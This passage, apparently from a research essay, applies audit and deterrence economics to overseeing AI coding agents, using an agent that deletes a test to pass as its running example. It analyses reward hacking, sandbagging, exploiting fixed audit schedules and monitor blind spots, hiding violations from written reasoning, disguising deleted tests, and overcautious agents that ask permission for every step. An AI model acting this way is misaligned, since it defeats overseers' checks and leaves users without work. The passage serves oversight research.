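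Avenhaus derives a condition of this kind for a state that has signed an arms control treaty. The state suffers one loss from a false alarm, a larger one if the inspector detects a violation, and makes a gain if a violation goes undetected. To translate, let the gain from an undetected violation be *g*, the loss from a false alarm *F*, and the loss from a detected violation *F* − *g*, since the agent in the running example keeps its gain even when caught. Legal behaviour is then better for an inspected state when

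−α*F* > −(1 − β)(*F* − *g*) + β*g*.

The right-hand side simplifies to *g* − (1 − β)*F*, so the inequality becomes *F*(1 − α − β) > *g*, which is the deterrence condition at *p* = 1. Some audit rate therefore deters rule-breaking exactly when Avenhaus's condition holds, and the lowest such rate is *g* divided by *F*(1 − α − β).

Avenhaus assumes that a false alarm hurts the state less than a detected violation, which is reasonable if the inspector can clear the matter up later. That assumption fails in the running example, where a false alarm hurts the agent slightly more because it receives the full penalty without having gained anything. The algebra still works, but the equal weight of the two errors depends on the agent receiving the full penalty for a false alarm. If the overseer could later reverse most wrongful findings, reducing the agent's loss from a false alarm to a tenth of *F*,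 α would count for only a tenth as much as β.

Agarwal and colleagues find the same factor, 1 − α − β, in their game between a solver and an auditor. When verdicts are noisy, the solver's incentive to behave depends on this factor, which is the probability that the judge condemns a bad answer minus the probability that it condemns a good one. They also let the solver slip, so that it sometimes produces a bad answer when aiming for a good one, or a good answer when aiming for a bad one. If each kind of slip happens 5% of the time, the incentive shrinks by a tenth and the required audit rate rises by a ninth. The running example doesn't need this correction, because α already includes the agent's honest errors and a violation never turns into compliance by accident.

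### Dividing a limited budget among unequal tasks

So far every task has offered the same gain, but a stuck agent gains more from deleting a test than one that can fix the bug. Suppose 800 of 1,000 tasks are routine and offer a gain of 0.5, and the other 200 are hard and offer a gain of 3. The average gain is still 1. The penalty and the test are the same for both, so the lowest audit rate that deters rule-breaking is 0.5/7.9, or 6.3%, for routine tasks and 3/7.9, or 38%, for hard ones.

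| Plan | Audit rate, routine tasks | Audit rate, hard tasks | Audits | Tasks on which the agent violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate, set for the average gain | 12.7% | 12.7% | 127 | 200 |
| One rate, set for the hard tasks | 38% | 38% | 380 | 0 |
| Rates in proportion to the gain | 6.3% | 38% | 127 | 0 |
| 100 audits, remainder spread over all hard tasks | 6.3% | 24.7% | 100 | 200 |
| 100 audits, remainder concentrated | 6.3% | 38% on 130 tasks, 0% on 70 | 100 | 70 |
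| 100 audits, net gains equalised | 3.7% | 35.3% | 100 | 1,000 |

An overseer that knows only the average gain from breaking the rules would audit 12.7% of all tasks. That rate is twice what the routine tasks need but only a third of what the hard ones need, so the agent breaks the rules on every hard task. If the overseer instead sets each task's audit rate in proportion to the gain, the same 127 audits deter every violation.

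Avenhaus reports the same pattern in arms control, where inspectors have to put more effort into places where violators gain more. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) finds that a regulator relying on audited reports also has to raise the probability of detection as the private gain from lying rises. Because large gains are harder to police, the regulator allows smaller differences in activity, which reduces the gain from lying. An overseer of AI agents could similarly reduce the gain from breaking rules on hard tasks. Lowering it from 3 to 1, perhaps by giving some credit for an honest report that the bug remains, would cut the number of audits needed there from 76 to 25.

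The test may also be less accurate on some tasks than on others. If the evidence is less clear on hard tasks, raising β to 0.8, the lowest audit rate that deters rule-breaking on those tasks doubles to 77%, and if β reaches 0.85, no audit rate deters it. The overseer would have to estimate both the gain and the test errors for each type of task, and the test errors are probably harder to estimate.

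Suppose the overseer can run only 100 audits, too few to deter every violation. One audit protects about 16 routine tasks but fewer than three hard ones, so if all violations do equal damage, the overseer should protect the routine tasks first. That takes 51 audits. Spreading the other 49 over all the hard tasks gives a rate of 24.7%, which catches a few violations but deters none. It is better to audit 130 of the hard tasks at the full 38% rate and leave the other 70 unaudited. The overseer should protect the hard tasks first only if a violation on one does more than six times as much damage as a violation on a routine task, because the gain on hard tasks is six times as large.

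The overseer can benefit from giving up on some tasks only if the agent can tell which ones they are, for instance because they all belong to one project. Otherwise the agent faces the average audit rate of 24.7% on every hard task and breaks the rules on all of them. Letting the agent know is the opposite of the usual advice to keep it guessing, and giving up on tasks would be a bad idea if they were the dangerous ones.

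*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) also discusses a different aim, making the largest gain from lying as small as possible. One way to do this is "water-filling", in which the overseer adds audits to the most tempting category until it is no more tempting than the next, then adds audits to both together, and so on until the budget runs out. In the example, this leaves the agent with the same net gain of 0.21 on every task. An agent that follows its incentives exactly would then break the rules on all 1,000 tasks, the worst result in the table. But an agent whose trained reluctance to break rules outweighs a gain of 0.21 would comply on all of them. Which plan is better depends on how sharply the agent responds to small incentives.

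In *Audit Games* (2013), Blocki, Christin and colleagues let the auditor choose the penalty as well. Their example is a hospital whose employees might look at patients' records without permission. The hospital can audit one of *n* targets. It commits to an audit probability for each target and to a punishment level, and an employee who knows these picks the target that suits him best. Heavy fines harm the hospital even if it catches no one, because they make the workplace fearful. In the model, auditing the target the employee picked always exposes the violation.

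If the punishment were fixed, the hospital could find the best audit probabilities by linear programming, a fast, standard method. For each target, it would assume that the employee preferred that target and solve the problem, then keep the best of the solutions. If it must also choose the punishment, the constraints multiply two unknowns, the audit probability and the punishment, and the standard methods fail. Trying punishment levels on a fine grid could take exponentially long, and repeatedly halving the range of levels can miss the best one because the hospital's payoff may have several peaks.

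Blocki and colleagues get around this by using the fact that, except in some boundary cases they handle separately, the optimal policy gives each target the employee doesn't attack either no audits or just enough to make it exactly as attractive as the attacked one. Any further audits would do more good on the attacked target. For each target the employee might attack, this leaves only about *n* patterns to check, and checking each one means finding the roots of a polynomial. Their algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best policy in time polynomial in the number of targets. The hospital wastes the audits it does beyond the point of indifference. The overseer with 100 audits does too few to reach that point, so those audits are wasted too.

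### Random audits and fixed schedules

Suppose the overseer audits every seventh task. Its audit rate is 14.3%, above 12.7%, but an agent that has worked out the pattern can comply on every seventh task and break the rules on the six in between without ever being caught. If the overseer picks the same number of tasks at random, the agent faces a 14.3% chance of an audit on each task and does better to comply.

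An audit schedule can fail even if the agent never reasons about it. If the overseer always audits the first task of a session, or only tasks in a certain format, training can produce good behaviour on those tasks and leave bad behaviour on the rest. The deterrence condition has to hold separately for every group of tasks that the agent can tell apart, whether by reasoning or by habit. A schedule that gave the agent no clues would work as well as random draws, but it would depend on the overseer having thought of every possible clue.

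An agent can also exploit a fixed number of audits. If an overseer audits exactly 127 tasks out of 1,000, an agent that sees each audit happen can violate safely once the last one is over, which is Dresher's old problem. Deciding at random for each task separately avoids this, though the number of audits then varies, usually between about 106 and 148 per 1,000 tasks. The timing of the draw also matters. In a training scheme that Agarwal and colleagues propose, the draw takes place only after the agent has submitted its answer, and neither the agent nor the auditor sees the result beforehand.

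Random audits have a drawback for anyone who has to trust the overseer. Pollrich (2017) points out in *Mediated audits* that outsiders find it extremely difficult to check whether someone is sticking to a random audit policy.

### Letting the report decide

The overseer usually sees the agent's own report before deciding whether to audit. Economists study such decisions as problems of *costly state verification*, in which one party knows something, such as how much a project earned, and the other can find out only by paying for an audit.

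Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, used this idea to explain why so many firms borrow at a fixed repayment instead of sharing their profits with investors. Only the firm knows what it earned, so if the repayment varied without an audit, the firm would always report the earnings that led to the smallest repayment. The repayment therefore has to be fixed unless the investor audits. If the firm claims it earned too little to pay the fixed sum, the investor audits, and the firm pays less. This is an ordinary loan, with bankruptcy as the audit. In Townsend's model, under the best contract of this kind, the investor audits only low reports.

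Low reports are suspicious here because the firm gains by claiming to be poor. A coding agent usually gains by claiming success, so the overseer should audit claims that the bug is fixed and skip most admissions of failure. If the agent admits failure on 200 of 1,000 tasks and gets no score for them, auditing 12.7% of the other 800 takes about 101 audits, compared with 127 for all 1,000. If an agent is sandbagging, meaning that it gains by looking weak, the overseer should audit it when it fails.

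Under Townsend's loan contract, the investor audits every low report, but he showed that this can be wasteful. Suppose a firm's earnings are either high or low. If the firm reports low earnings when they were high, it is certain to be audited, and the investor can then take everything it has. That threat is stronger than necessary, because the firm would still tell the truth if the investor audited slightly fewer low reports. The firm, which bears the cost of audits in this model, would be better off, and the investor would be no worse off. Townsend called this a major criticism of the contract in which every low report is audited.

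Later work on taxation found that random audits are optimal under very general conditions, and that taxpayers whom an audit finds truthful should get a reward. The design in *Tight Samurai Accountant* (2025) allows for such a reward. The taxpayer makes an advance payment, the chance of an audit depends on the amount paid, and the refund can depend on whether an audit took place.

If the agent receives a bonus *R* whenever an audit clears it, a compliant agent receives the bonus in a share 1 − α of its audits and a violating agent receives it in a share β. The deterrence condition then becomes *p*(*F* + *R*)(1 − α − β) ≥ *g*, so the bonus has the same effect as raising the penalty by *R*. In the running example, a bonus of 5 reduces the lowest audit rate that deters violations from 12.7% to 10.1%. This could be useful where the overseer can't raise the penalty.

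Das and colleagues study reports that can take many values. Their main example is Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit limited to people with assets below $2,000. Each applicant has a true type and reports a type, and reporting a higher type brings a larger payment. The agency announces an audit probability for each possible report. Applicants then choose the reports that suit them best, and if several outcomes are possible, the agency assumes the worst one for itself.

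For any set of audit probabilities, the value of a lie is the payment for the false report minus the audit probability times the penalty, and it is the same for everyone who tells that lie. Applicants therefore tell the truth if their honest payment is higher than the value of the best lie, and all tell that lie if it is lower. This means an algorithm needs to compare only about *m*² candidate policies for *m* types of report to get arbitrarily close to the optimum. Das and colleagues also prove that a larger penalty or cheaper audits never leave the agency worse off, since it can respond to a larger penalty by auditing proportionally less.

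There may be no exact optimal audit rate. In their example, there are two types, with payments of 1 and 2, and a penalty of 4 for falsely claiming the higher payment. At an audit rate of exactly 25%, low types are indifferent between lying and telling the truth. In the worst case they all lie, and the agency's payoff is 0.25. At any rate slightly above 25%, they all tell the truth, and its payoff is close to 1.875. No rate above 25% is optimal, because one closer to 25% is always better. The same applies to the 12.7% in the running example. An overseer would be wise to audit somewhat more often than that, especially because it has only estimates of *g*, α and β.

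In their simulations, the best policies audit higher claims more often and almost never audit the lowest. Sometimes the agency does best to tolerate lying, for example when nearly everyone qualifies for the top payment and audits would cost more than they saved. As long as penalties rise proportionally no faster than payments, the agency does just as well by fixing its audit rates in advance as by waiting to see the whole distribution of reports. If the number of audits is capped at a very low level, everyone can end up claiming the top type whatever the agency does, and it should then use all its audits on those claims.

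*Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) derives a related policy for a principal that distributes a good among *n* recipients and can audit only *k* of them. The principal audits a random selection of those who claim more than a cutoff, and it also adjusts how much it hands out to keep recipients honest.

All of these models assume that an audit reveals the truth, and Das and colleagues list noisy verification among their open problems. Multiplying their penalties by 1 − α − β wouldn't be enough, because once an audit can wrongly flag an honest applicant, the payoff from telling the truth also depends on the audit rate. Someone with a strong claim might then understate it to avoid scrutiny. The two-type example above avoids this problem because the agent can't choose which type of task it gets.

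### Audits aimed by a monitor

Agarwal and colleagues do allow for noise in a scheme that aims audits using something other than the agent's report. A cheap automatic monitor reads every answer and flags suspicious ones. A more expensive judge then reviews all the flagged answers, plus a random share of the others. Since violations and compliant work no longer face the same audit rate, the deterrence condition changes. Writing *p*ᵥ for the audit rate on violations and *p*꜀ for the rate on compliant tasks, it becomes

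*F*(*p*ᵥ(1 − β) − *p*꜀α) ≥ *g*.

Even a weak monitor that flags only 10% of violations and 2% of compliant tasks would greatly reduce the number of audits needed. In the running example, the overseer would need to audit 2.8% of the unflagged tasks at random. If the agent complies, the total is about 48 audits per 1,000 tasks, compared with 127 without the monitor.

The saving lasts only as long as the agent doesn't adapt to the monitor. If the agent finds a kind of violation that the monitor never flags, only the random audits can catch it, and a 2.8% audit rate is far too low to deter it. The random rate would have to go back up to 12.7%, in addition to the audits of flagged work. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the flagging rates can drift as the agents adapt, and that the judge may be more or less accurate on flagged answers than on answers in general. An overseer that lowers its random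 audit rate because it has a monitor relies on the monitor to catch new kinds of violation as well as those it already detects.

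## Penalties when the cause of a failure is unclear

When an audit finds that an agent deleted a test but can't determine why, the overseer still has to decide whether to penalise the agent. It can penalise every failure regardless of cause, which lawyers call *strict liability*, or excuse every failure whose cause is unclear. It can also penalise only the failures that look suspicious enough, as the attribution test does, or increase the penalty with how suspicious a failure looks.

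Not penalizing failures whose cause is unclear is the mildest policy for honest agents, but it can't deter an agent whose violations always leave some doubt. The other policies can all deter violations, but they differ in how many audits they need and how much they burden an agent that complies.

### Strict liability and the attribution test

Under strict liability, the overseer doesn't have to determine why the agent failed. An audit of a violation always ends in a penalty, so β is 0. An audit of a compliant task ends in a penalty whenever the agent has failed by accident, so α is the full honest error rate of 0.05. The lowest audit rate that deters violations is then 1/(20 × 0.95), or 5.3%, which is just above the 5% that perfect audits would need and well below the 12.7% that the attribution test needs.

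A complying agent's expected loss from undeserved penalties is *p*α*F* per task, which we can call the *wrongful burden*. Under strict liability it is 0.053 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.053 per task. With the test it is 0.127 × 0.005 × 20 = 0.013. Over 1,000 tasks, strict liability leads on average to 53 audits and between two and three penalties for honest errors, while the test leads to 127 audits and fewer than one such penalty.

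Which policy costs the overseer less depends on *K*, its cost for each wrongful finding. This comparison assumes that a penalty for an honest error costs the same under either policy. If *K* is 10, as in the running example, strict liability costs the overseer 79 per 1,000 tasks and the test costs 133. The test costs less only when *K* is above 37.

One might expect a smaller penalty to lighten the burden on honest agents. It doesn't, if the overseer adjusts its audits to match. At the lowest audit rate that deters, *p* = *g*/(*F*(1 − α − β)), and so

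wrongful burden = *p*α*F* = *g*α/(1 − α − β).

Changing the size of the penalty doesn't change the total penalty imposed for honest errors. An overseer that halves the penalty has to double its audits to deter rule-breaking equally well, so it penalizes twice as many honest errors, each half as heavily.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by α shows what the burden does depend on:

wrongful burden = *g* / ((1 − β)/α − 1).

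The ratio (1 − β)/α is the probability that an audit ends in a penalty after a violation, divided by the same probability after compliance. It is 1/0.05 = 20 under strict liability and 0.4/0.005 = 80 with the test, which gives burdens of 1/19 and 1/79. The overseer can lighten the burden only by raising this ratio, through better evidence or a stricter standard of proof, or by reducing what the agent gains from a violation.

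The burden also grows quickly as honest errors become more common. If a complying agent fails 30% of the time, it loses 0.43 per task under strict liability and 0.08 under the test. An agent that could decline such tasks without penalty would have reason to do so, and training could teach it to decline work the overseer wanted done.

### Evidence thresholds and scaled penalties

An overseer has to decide how suspicious a failure must look before penalising it. Lando (2002), in *When is the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard Optimal?*, shows that a court that cares only about deterrence should penalise whenever the evidence is more likely to arise after a violation than after compliance. Penalising in these cases raises the expected penalty for breaking the rule more than the expected penalty for keeping it, while penalising in any other case does the reverse.

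In the running example, this rule amounts to strict liability. A failure is itself evidence of a violation, because every violation results in a failure and only 5% of compliant tasks do. Even a failure that the attribution test classifies as an honest error is evidence of a violation. This result occurs in 60% of audited violations and only 4.5% of audited compliant tasks, so it is 13 times as likely after a violation. Not penalizing these failures would strengthen deterrence only if complying agents failed on more than two-thirds of their tasks.

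This looks perverse, because when the agent violates on 2% of tasks, a failure that the test has cleared has only a 21% chance of being a violation. But Lando distinguishes the weight of the evidence from the probability of guilt, and argues that only the first matters for deterrence. He imagines two subcultures, one in which hardly anybody would consider theft and one in which almost everybody steals when it pays. If the evidence against a member of each is identical, a court concerned only with deterrence should give both the same verdict, although one is much more likely to be guilty. The fine is meant to influence the few people in the honest group who might be tempted.

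If strict liability works, the agent complies on every task, so every penalty falls on an honest error. Even if the overseer knows this, it must still impose the penalties, because the prospect of them keeps the agent compliant.

Lando leaves a suspect's criminal record out of the evidence because it concerns his character rather than what he did this time. In Ariel Rubinstein's model of accidental offences, by contrast, the penalty depends on the record.

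According to Lando, an overseer concerned only with deterrence should impose the maximum penalty or none, and has no reason to scale the penalty to the evidence. The table compares some possibilities using the same attribution test.

| Policy | Penalty if the test finds a violation | Penalty if it finds an honest error | Lowest audit rate that deters | Wrongful burden per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
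| Attribution test | 20 | 0 | 12.7% | 0.013 |
| Penalty in proportion to the chance of a violation | 12.4 | 4.3 | 13.7% | 0.035 |
| Full penalty for findings, small one for the rest | 20 | 5 | 9.4% | 0.030 |
| Strict liability | 20 | 20 | 5.3% | 0.053 |

The second policy multiplies the full penalty by the chance that the failure was a violation, 62% or 21%. It needs more audits than the plain test and places nearly three times the burden on honest agents, because it reduces the penalty for the failures most likely to be violations. It may still feel fair. The third policy keeps the full penalty for those failures and adds a small one for the rest, so the overseer can choose between fewer audits and a lighter burden. An agent that responds only to averages would react the same way if the overseer instead imposed the full penalty on a random quarter of the cleared failures.

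### Rare audits with very large penalties

If the burden on honest agents doesn't depend on the size of the penalty, an overseer might as well set a huge penalty and rarely audit. Economists know this idea from Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968), which adds up what crime costs society: the harm done by offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. Suppose that the number of offences depends only on the expected penalty, which is the probability of conviction times the punishment. A government can then halve the probability and double the punishment without changing the number of offences, and it saves money on police and courts. It can keep doing this, so the cheapest policy is a probability close to zero with a punishment large enough to compensate.

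In the running example, raising the penalty from 20 to 2,000 would reduce the lowest audit rate that deters rule-breaking from 12.7% to 0.127%, or about one task in 790. Whether this is a good idea depends on several assumptions.

Becker's argument holds only if offenders care just about the expected penalty or dislike risk. If they dislike risk, a rare, severe punishment deters even better than a frequent, mild one. The argument fails if offenders like risk, and Becker thought that many do. He cites studies by Smigel and Ehrlich of seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the probability of conviction usually had more effect than the length of the sentence. If offenders do like risk, moderate punishments with a fair chance of conviction work better than rare, severe ones.

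Combining very large penalties with rare audits raises a different problem in AI training, because an agent in training learns from the penalties it actually receives. Suppose a training run covers 10,000 tasks and the agent breaks the rules on 2% of them. With a penalty of 20 and an audit rate of 12.7%, the overseer would audit about 25 violations and penalise about 10. With a penalty of 2,000 and an audit rate of 0.127%, the overseer would penalise an average of 0.1 violations per run. About nine in ten such runs would contain no penalties, and the agent would learn that violations increase its reward. In the tenth, a single huge penalty could change the model unpredictably. The extreme policy therefore makes sense only for an agent that knows about the penalty in advance and takes it into account.

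Becker's model also contains no wrongful convictions. Adding them limits the savings from his policy of raising penalties and auditing less, but the policy still lowers the overseer's total costs. Per million tasks, wrongful findings fall from 633 to about six, but the penalty for each rises from 20 to 2,000, so the total burden on the agent stays the same. If the overseer's own cost *K* rises in proportion to the penalty, its losses from wrongful findings also stay the same, at about 6 per 1,000 tasks, while its spending on audits falls from 127 to just over 1.

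Becker's extreme of very large penalties and rare audits stops being the best choice if the harm from a mistaken penalty grows faster than the penalty itself. Withdrawing a good model from service because of one misunderstood command may do far more than a hundred times the damage of a small deduction from its score. Suppose *K* rises with the square of the penalty, starting from 10 when the penalty is 20. The overseer's total cost per 1,000 tasks is then 133 at a penalty of 20 and 634 at a penalty of 2,000. It is lowest, at 57, when the penalty is about 89 and the audit rate is 2.8%. This penalty is larger and audits are rarer than in the running example, but both are still far from Becker's extreme.

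The argument holds even when punishment is costly. Becker distinguishes fines, which cost society almost nothing because the money goes to somebody else, from prison, which hurts the prisoner and also has to be paid for. But if sentences double and convictions halve, total spending on prisons stays the same. A more serious problem for the argument is effects that depend on how severe each punishment is. Becker gives the example of judges and juries who refuse to convict when the sentence seems too harsh, and notes that eighteenth-century England had the death penalty for many lesser crimes but seldom carried it out.

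Reviewers of AI systems could behave like those juries. Suppose a fivefold increase in the penalty, to 100, makes them so cautious that they mistake only 1% of honest errors for violations. If the two curves of suspicion scores are one standard deviation apart, they will then miss 91% of violations. The lowest audit rate that deters violations is then about 11%, only slightly below the 12.7% needed with the smaller penalty.

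Finally, an overseer can't always raise the penalty. A person's wealth limits the fine he can pay, and an agent that can change its identity escapes much of its penalty. In such cases, the overseer can use the largest penalty it has and work out the audit rate from that. If audits are limited instead, it can work out the penalty from the audit rate. With the running example's test, an overseer that can audit only 5% of tasks needs a penalty of 51. This agrees with Jeremy Bentham's rule that a less certain punishment should be more severe. Becker points out that the rule holds when the probability of punishment is fixed, but that a government able to choose both probability and severity will often want to raise them together, for instance against more harmful crimes.

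### Convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty

The deterrence condition gives α and β the same weight. Economists credit this result to Ivan Png, who in 1986 modelled how both errors affect people's decisions about whether to obey the law. The result conflicts with the legal tradition that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. An overseer that cares only about deterrence should apparently accept an increase in one error rate in exchange for an equal decrease in the other. Several economists have disputed this conclusion, for different reasons.

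One objection concerns attitudes to risk. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, observe that a convicted thief who keeps what he stole is richer than an innocent person convicted by mistake. If losing the same amount of money hurts more when a person has less, the same fine hurts the innocent person more. Additional wrongful convictions then make honesty less appealing by a greater amount than additional wrongful acquittals make crime more appealing.

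They tested this in Milan with 192 students. Each student could take €10 from another participant. A thief who was caught paid a €10 fine but kept the stolen money, so stealing gained nothing when every thief was caught, yet 29% of the students still stole. In a first study with 48 students, the share rose to 81% when half of the thieves escaped punishment, and to 87% when half of the honest students were fined instead. In a second study, 144 students made just one decision each, and the gap was wider, with 75% stealing when thieves might escape and 92% when honest students might be fined.

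This seems to show that wrongful convictions are worse for deterrence, but the two situations also differed in the sums at stake. All of these students began with €10. The possible outcomes were €10 and €20 where thieves might escape, and €0 and €10 where honest students might be fined. Rizzolli and Stanca therefore ran two more versions with different starting sums. When students began with nothing and thieves might escape, the outcomes were again €0 and €10, and 94% stole. When students began with €20 and honest ones might be fined, the outcomes were €10 and €20, and 78% stole. With the same sums at stake, the type of error made no noticeable difference.

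The experiment also did not support another idea the researchers considered, that punishing people for doing what a rule demands undermines the rule. If an AI agent's training depends on its average score, a lost point counts the same however many points the agent has already gained. Equal weights therefore seem a reasonable starting assumption for such an agent, although one that reasons about its prospects might apply different weights.

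Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, makes a more basic objection. He separates mistakes about what someone did from mistakes about who did it. Someone who decides not to rob a bank can't be wrongly convicted of that robbery, because it never happens. He might still be convicted of somebody else's robbery, but he runs that risk whether or not he commits one of his own. Let *r* be the chance of being punished for another person's offence. The expected penalty is then (1 − β)*F* + *rF* for an offender and *rF* for an innocent person. The difference is (1 − β)*F*, so *r* doesn't affect the decision to offend.

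The deleted test involves a mistake about the act, which is the kind of wrongful finding that does weaken deterrence under Lando's distinction. If several agents shared a folder and the overseer blamed the wrong one, the mistake would be about identity. A complying agent would then be penalised, but this would not encourage violations. It would still weaken deterrence indirectly, because an investigation usually stops once it has found a culprit, and the real one goes free. Lando estimates that even if a tenth of all offences led to a wrongful conviction, and 30% of those cases would otherwise have ended with the arrest of the real offender, the expected penalty would fall by only about three percentage points. Garoupa and Rizzolli have criticised his argument.

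Lando also argues that equal weights apply only when people have two options. A driver who worries that the police will misread his speed can drive well below the limit. Wrongful findings may therefore make people more careful, sometimes more than the law intends, and may make some give up driving. Drivers are likely to go faster instead only when measurement is so poor that slowing down hardly helps them avoid a penalty.

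An AI agent usually has such intermediate options. It can list the contents of a folder before emptying it, or ask the user for permission. Suppose extra care cuts the honest error rate from 5% to 2.5%. At the lowest audit rates that deter rule-breaking, the agent saves 0.026 per task under strict liability, but only 0.006 with the attribution test. Strict liability therefore gives the agent about four times as much incentive to be careful. This is useful up to a point, but the same incentive could lead an agent to ask for permission before every command, and users would not want such an agent.

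Even if wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals weaken deterrence equally, the cost of punishment is a further reason to favour protecting the innocent. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2011), in *Better that ten guilty persons escape*, imagine a court that convicts when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold slightly above the level that deters best has almost no effect on deterrence, because the additional acquittals of the guilty and of the innocent offset each other. But it reduces the number of people punished, and punishment is expensive. The court should therefore set the threshold somewhat above the level that deters best. How much higher depends on the cost of punishment relative to the harm done by crime, which may be why criminal courts demand stronger proof than authorities that impose administrative fines.

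Their argument moves the overseer away from strict liability, but not very far in the running example. When the curves of suspicion scores are one standard deviation apart and each wrongful finding costs 10, the overseer minimises its total cost by penalising about two-thirds of honest errors, sparing only the least suspicious. If a wrongful finding costs 50, the best threshold leads it to penalise about 30% of honest errors. The running example's test, which results in penalties for 10%, would be the right choice only if wrongful findings cost considerably more than 50, or if the overseer had reasons other than cost for avoiding them. Fairness is one such reason for people, and Lando thinks it explains the legal tradition better than deterrence does.

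### Judging conduct without intent

Lawyers have argued for stricter standards for AI for a different reason. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) note that liability in much of the law, including criminal law, copyright and freedom of speech, depends on what someone intended. Current AI agents don't have intentions the way people do, so if liability kept depending on intent, companies might escape it simply because a program caused the harm. Ayres and Balkin propose that courts use objective standards, which are already familiar in other areas of law. These standards compare what the actor did with what the law requires, regardless of what the actor intended.

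An objective standard can be less harsh than strict liability. For the deleted test, the standard might be whether the agent looked inside the folder before emptying it, as a careful engineer would. Auditors can usually check this in the log. Suppose every violation falls below the standard, along with two-fifths of honest errors. Then α is 0.02 and β is 0, the lowest audit rate that deters is 5.1%, and the wrongful burden is 0.02. The audit rate and the burden are both lower than under strict liability, and the audit rate is far lower than under the attribution test. But the assumption that every violation falls below the standard could fail, because an agent could learn to look inside the folder first and delete the test anyway.

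In law, the penalty also falls on a person or company rather than on the agent. Ayres and Balkin stress that AI programs are not the responsible actors. Damages against a company don't change the agent's score, but they give the company a reason to train the agent differently or audit it more. Strict liability is also easier to justify for a developer, which can reduce the honest error rate, than for an agent that can't improve itself.

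Objective standards leave room for dispute about what a developer should have expected. In American negligence law, a defendant is generally liable only for harm of a foreseeable kind. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that responsibility would be misplaced if developers could escape liability by pleading that the exact chain of events was too novel or obscure to predict. A developer could foresee that a coding agent might delete something it shouldn't, even if nobody foresaw the particular command that emptied the test folder.

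Some lawyers want to keep intent. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They draw on experiments in which agents persisted in their goals and developed their own strategies, and argue that courts can apply the factors without treating AI systems as legal persons. Courts could then distinguish an agent that disables a test to get a better score from one that mistakes one folder for another. But this would also bring back the attribution test, with all its errors, whenever the factors conflict.

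### What penalties teach a model in training

A developer training its own model can penalise it without going to court, by deducting points from its score, but the deduction also affects what future violations look like. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the monitor penalised explicit mentions of nationality, and the model learned to slant its summaries instead.

The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose the attribution test always recognises a violation that the agent discusses in its reasoning, but misses 60% of those it doesn't mention. At an audit rate of 10%, an open violation scores 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1 on average, a silent one scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 20 = +0.2, and compliance scores −0.01. Training then makes open violations rarer and silent ones more common. Both kinds score worse than compliance only if the audit rate is above 12.7%.

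An overseer that relied on current error rates could easily set the audit rate too low. If half of all violations were open at first, the test would miss only 30% of them, and an audit rate of 7.2% would seem sufficient. At that rate, open violations would disappear and silent ones would become more common. The overseer would see far fewer suspicious passages in the agent's reasoning and might conclude that the penalty had worked.

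The overseer can create this pressure without penalising the reasoning itself. If it concludes from the agent's reasoning that a failure was a violation and deducts points for it, the agent still scores better by writing something else. A developer can avoid this by using the reasoning to find where violations occur, then correcting the tasks or scoring that rewarded them, while basing penalties only on what the agent did. This weakens the attribution test during training, since the written reasoning is often the clearest evidence of why an agent did something.

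This gives strict liability an advantage that doesn't appear in the comparison of audit rates. When every failure gets the same penalty, an agent gains nothing by making a violation look like an honest error, so training doesn't reward it for learning how. Under the attribution test, every violation that passes as an error scores 1, so *b* is likely to rise as training continues. A developer may reasonably accept a wrongful burden of 0.053 instead of 0.013 to keep the evidence intact, provided it watches for agents that become too cautious to be useful.

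Strict liability still gives the agent a reason to hide the failure itself. The running example rules this out by assuming that an audit finds every failure on the task it covers. Real audits miss some failures, and an agent that replaced the deleted test with an empty file of the same name might escape any penalty. Penalising every failure that auditors find can therefore also teach agents to hide failures, which is one argument for reducing the penalty when an agent reports its own failure.

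## Judging a long record instead of a single case

An overseer that finds one deleted test may never learn why the agent deleted it. But suppose audits of 10,000 tasks find 700 failures, when honest errors should account for about 500. The overseer can then be almost certain that the agent broke the rules, even if it can't tell which of the 700 failures were violations. Judging the whole record doesn't require a test that separates violations from honest errors in each case, and it lets the overseer leave most honest errors unpunished.

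### Punishing accidents or inviting offences

Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, analysed a policy of judging a long record instead of a single case, for offences that the same person might commit many times. One of his examples is a taxpayer who leaves some income off his return and swears he forgot it. Another is a driver whose unlit headlight may have failed on the way.

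He begins with a single encounter. Society announces whether it will punish the offence, and the individual then either commits it deliberately or refrains. If the individual refrains, the offence may still happen by accident, with a probability that corresponds to the honest error rate ε. Society sees whether the offence happened, but not whether it was deliberate. The table gives society's payoff first and the individual's second.

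| | Refrains, no accident | Refrains, accident happens | Offends deliberately |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Society punishes** | 4; 3 | 1; 1 | between 1 and 3; 2 |
| **Society is lenient** | 4; 3 | 3; 4 | 2; 4 |

Rubinstein chose these numbers for convenience, and his analysis depends only on their order, but it helps to treat them as ordinary values and set ε at 5%. If society punishes, refraining is worth 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.90 to the individual and offending is worth 2, so he refrains. If society is lenient, refraining is worth 3.05 and offending is worth 4, so he offends. Society gets 3.85 by punishing and 2 by being lenient, so it punishes, including some people who offended by accident. Both would do better if society were lenient and the individual still refrained, since society would get 3.95 and the individual 3.05. They can't reach that outcome in a single encounter, because leniency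 removes his reason to refrain.

The economist Rasmusen (2001) remarks in his reading notes that a person benefits as much from an unpunished accident as from a deliberate offence. That makes sense for underpaid tax, and it also fits the deleted test. An agent that empties the wrong folder by mistake gets the same clean result as one that does it on purpose.

### The policy for repeated offences

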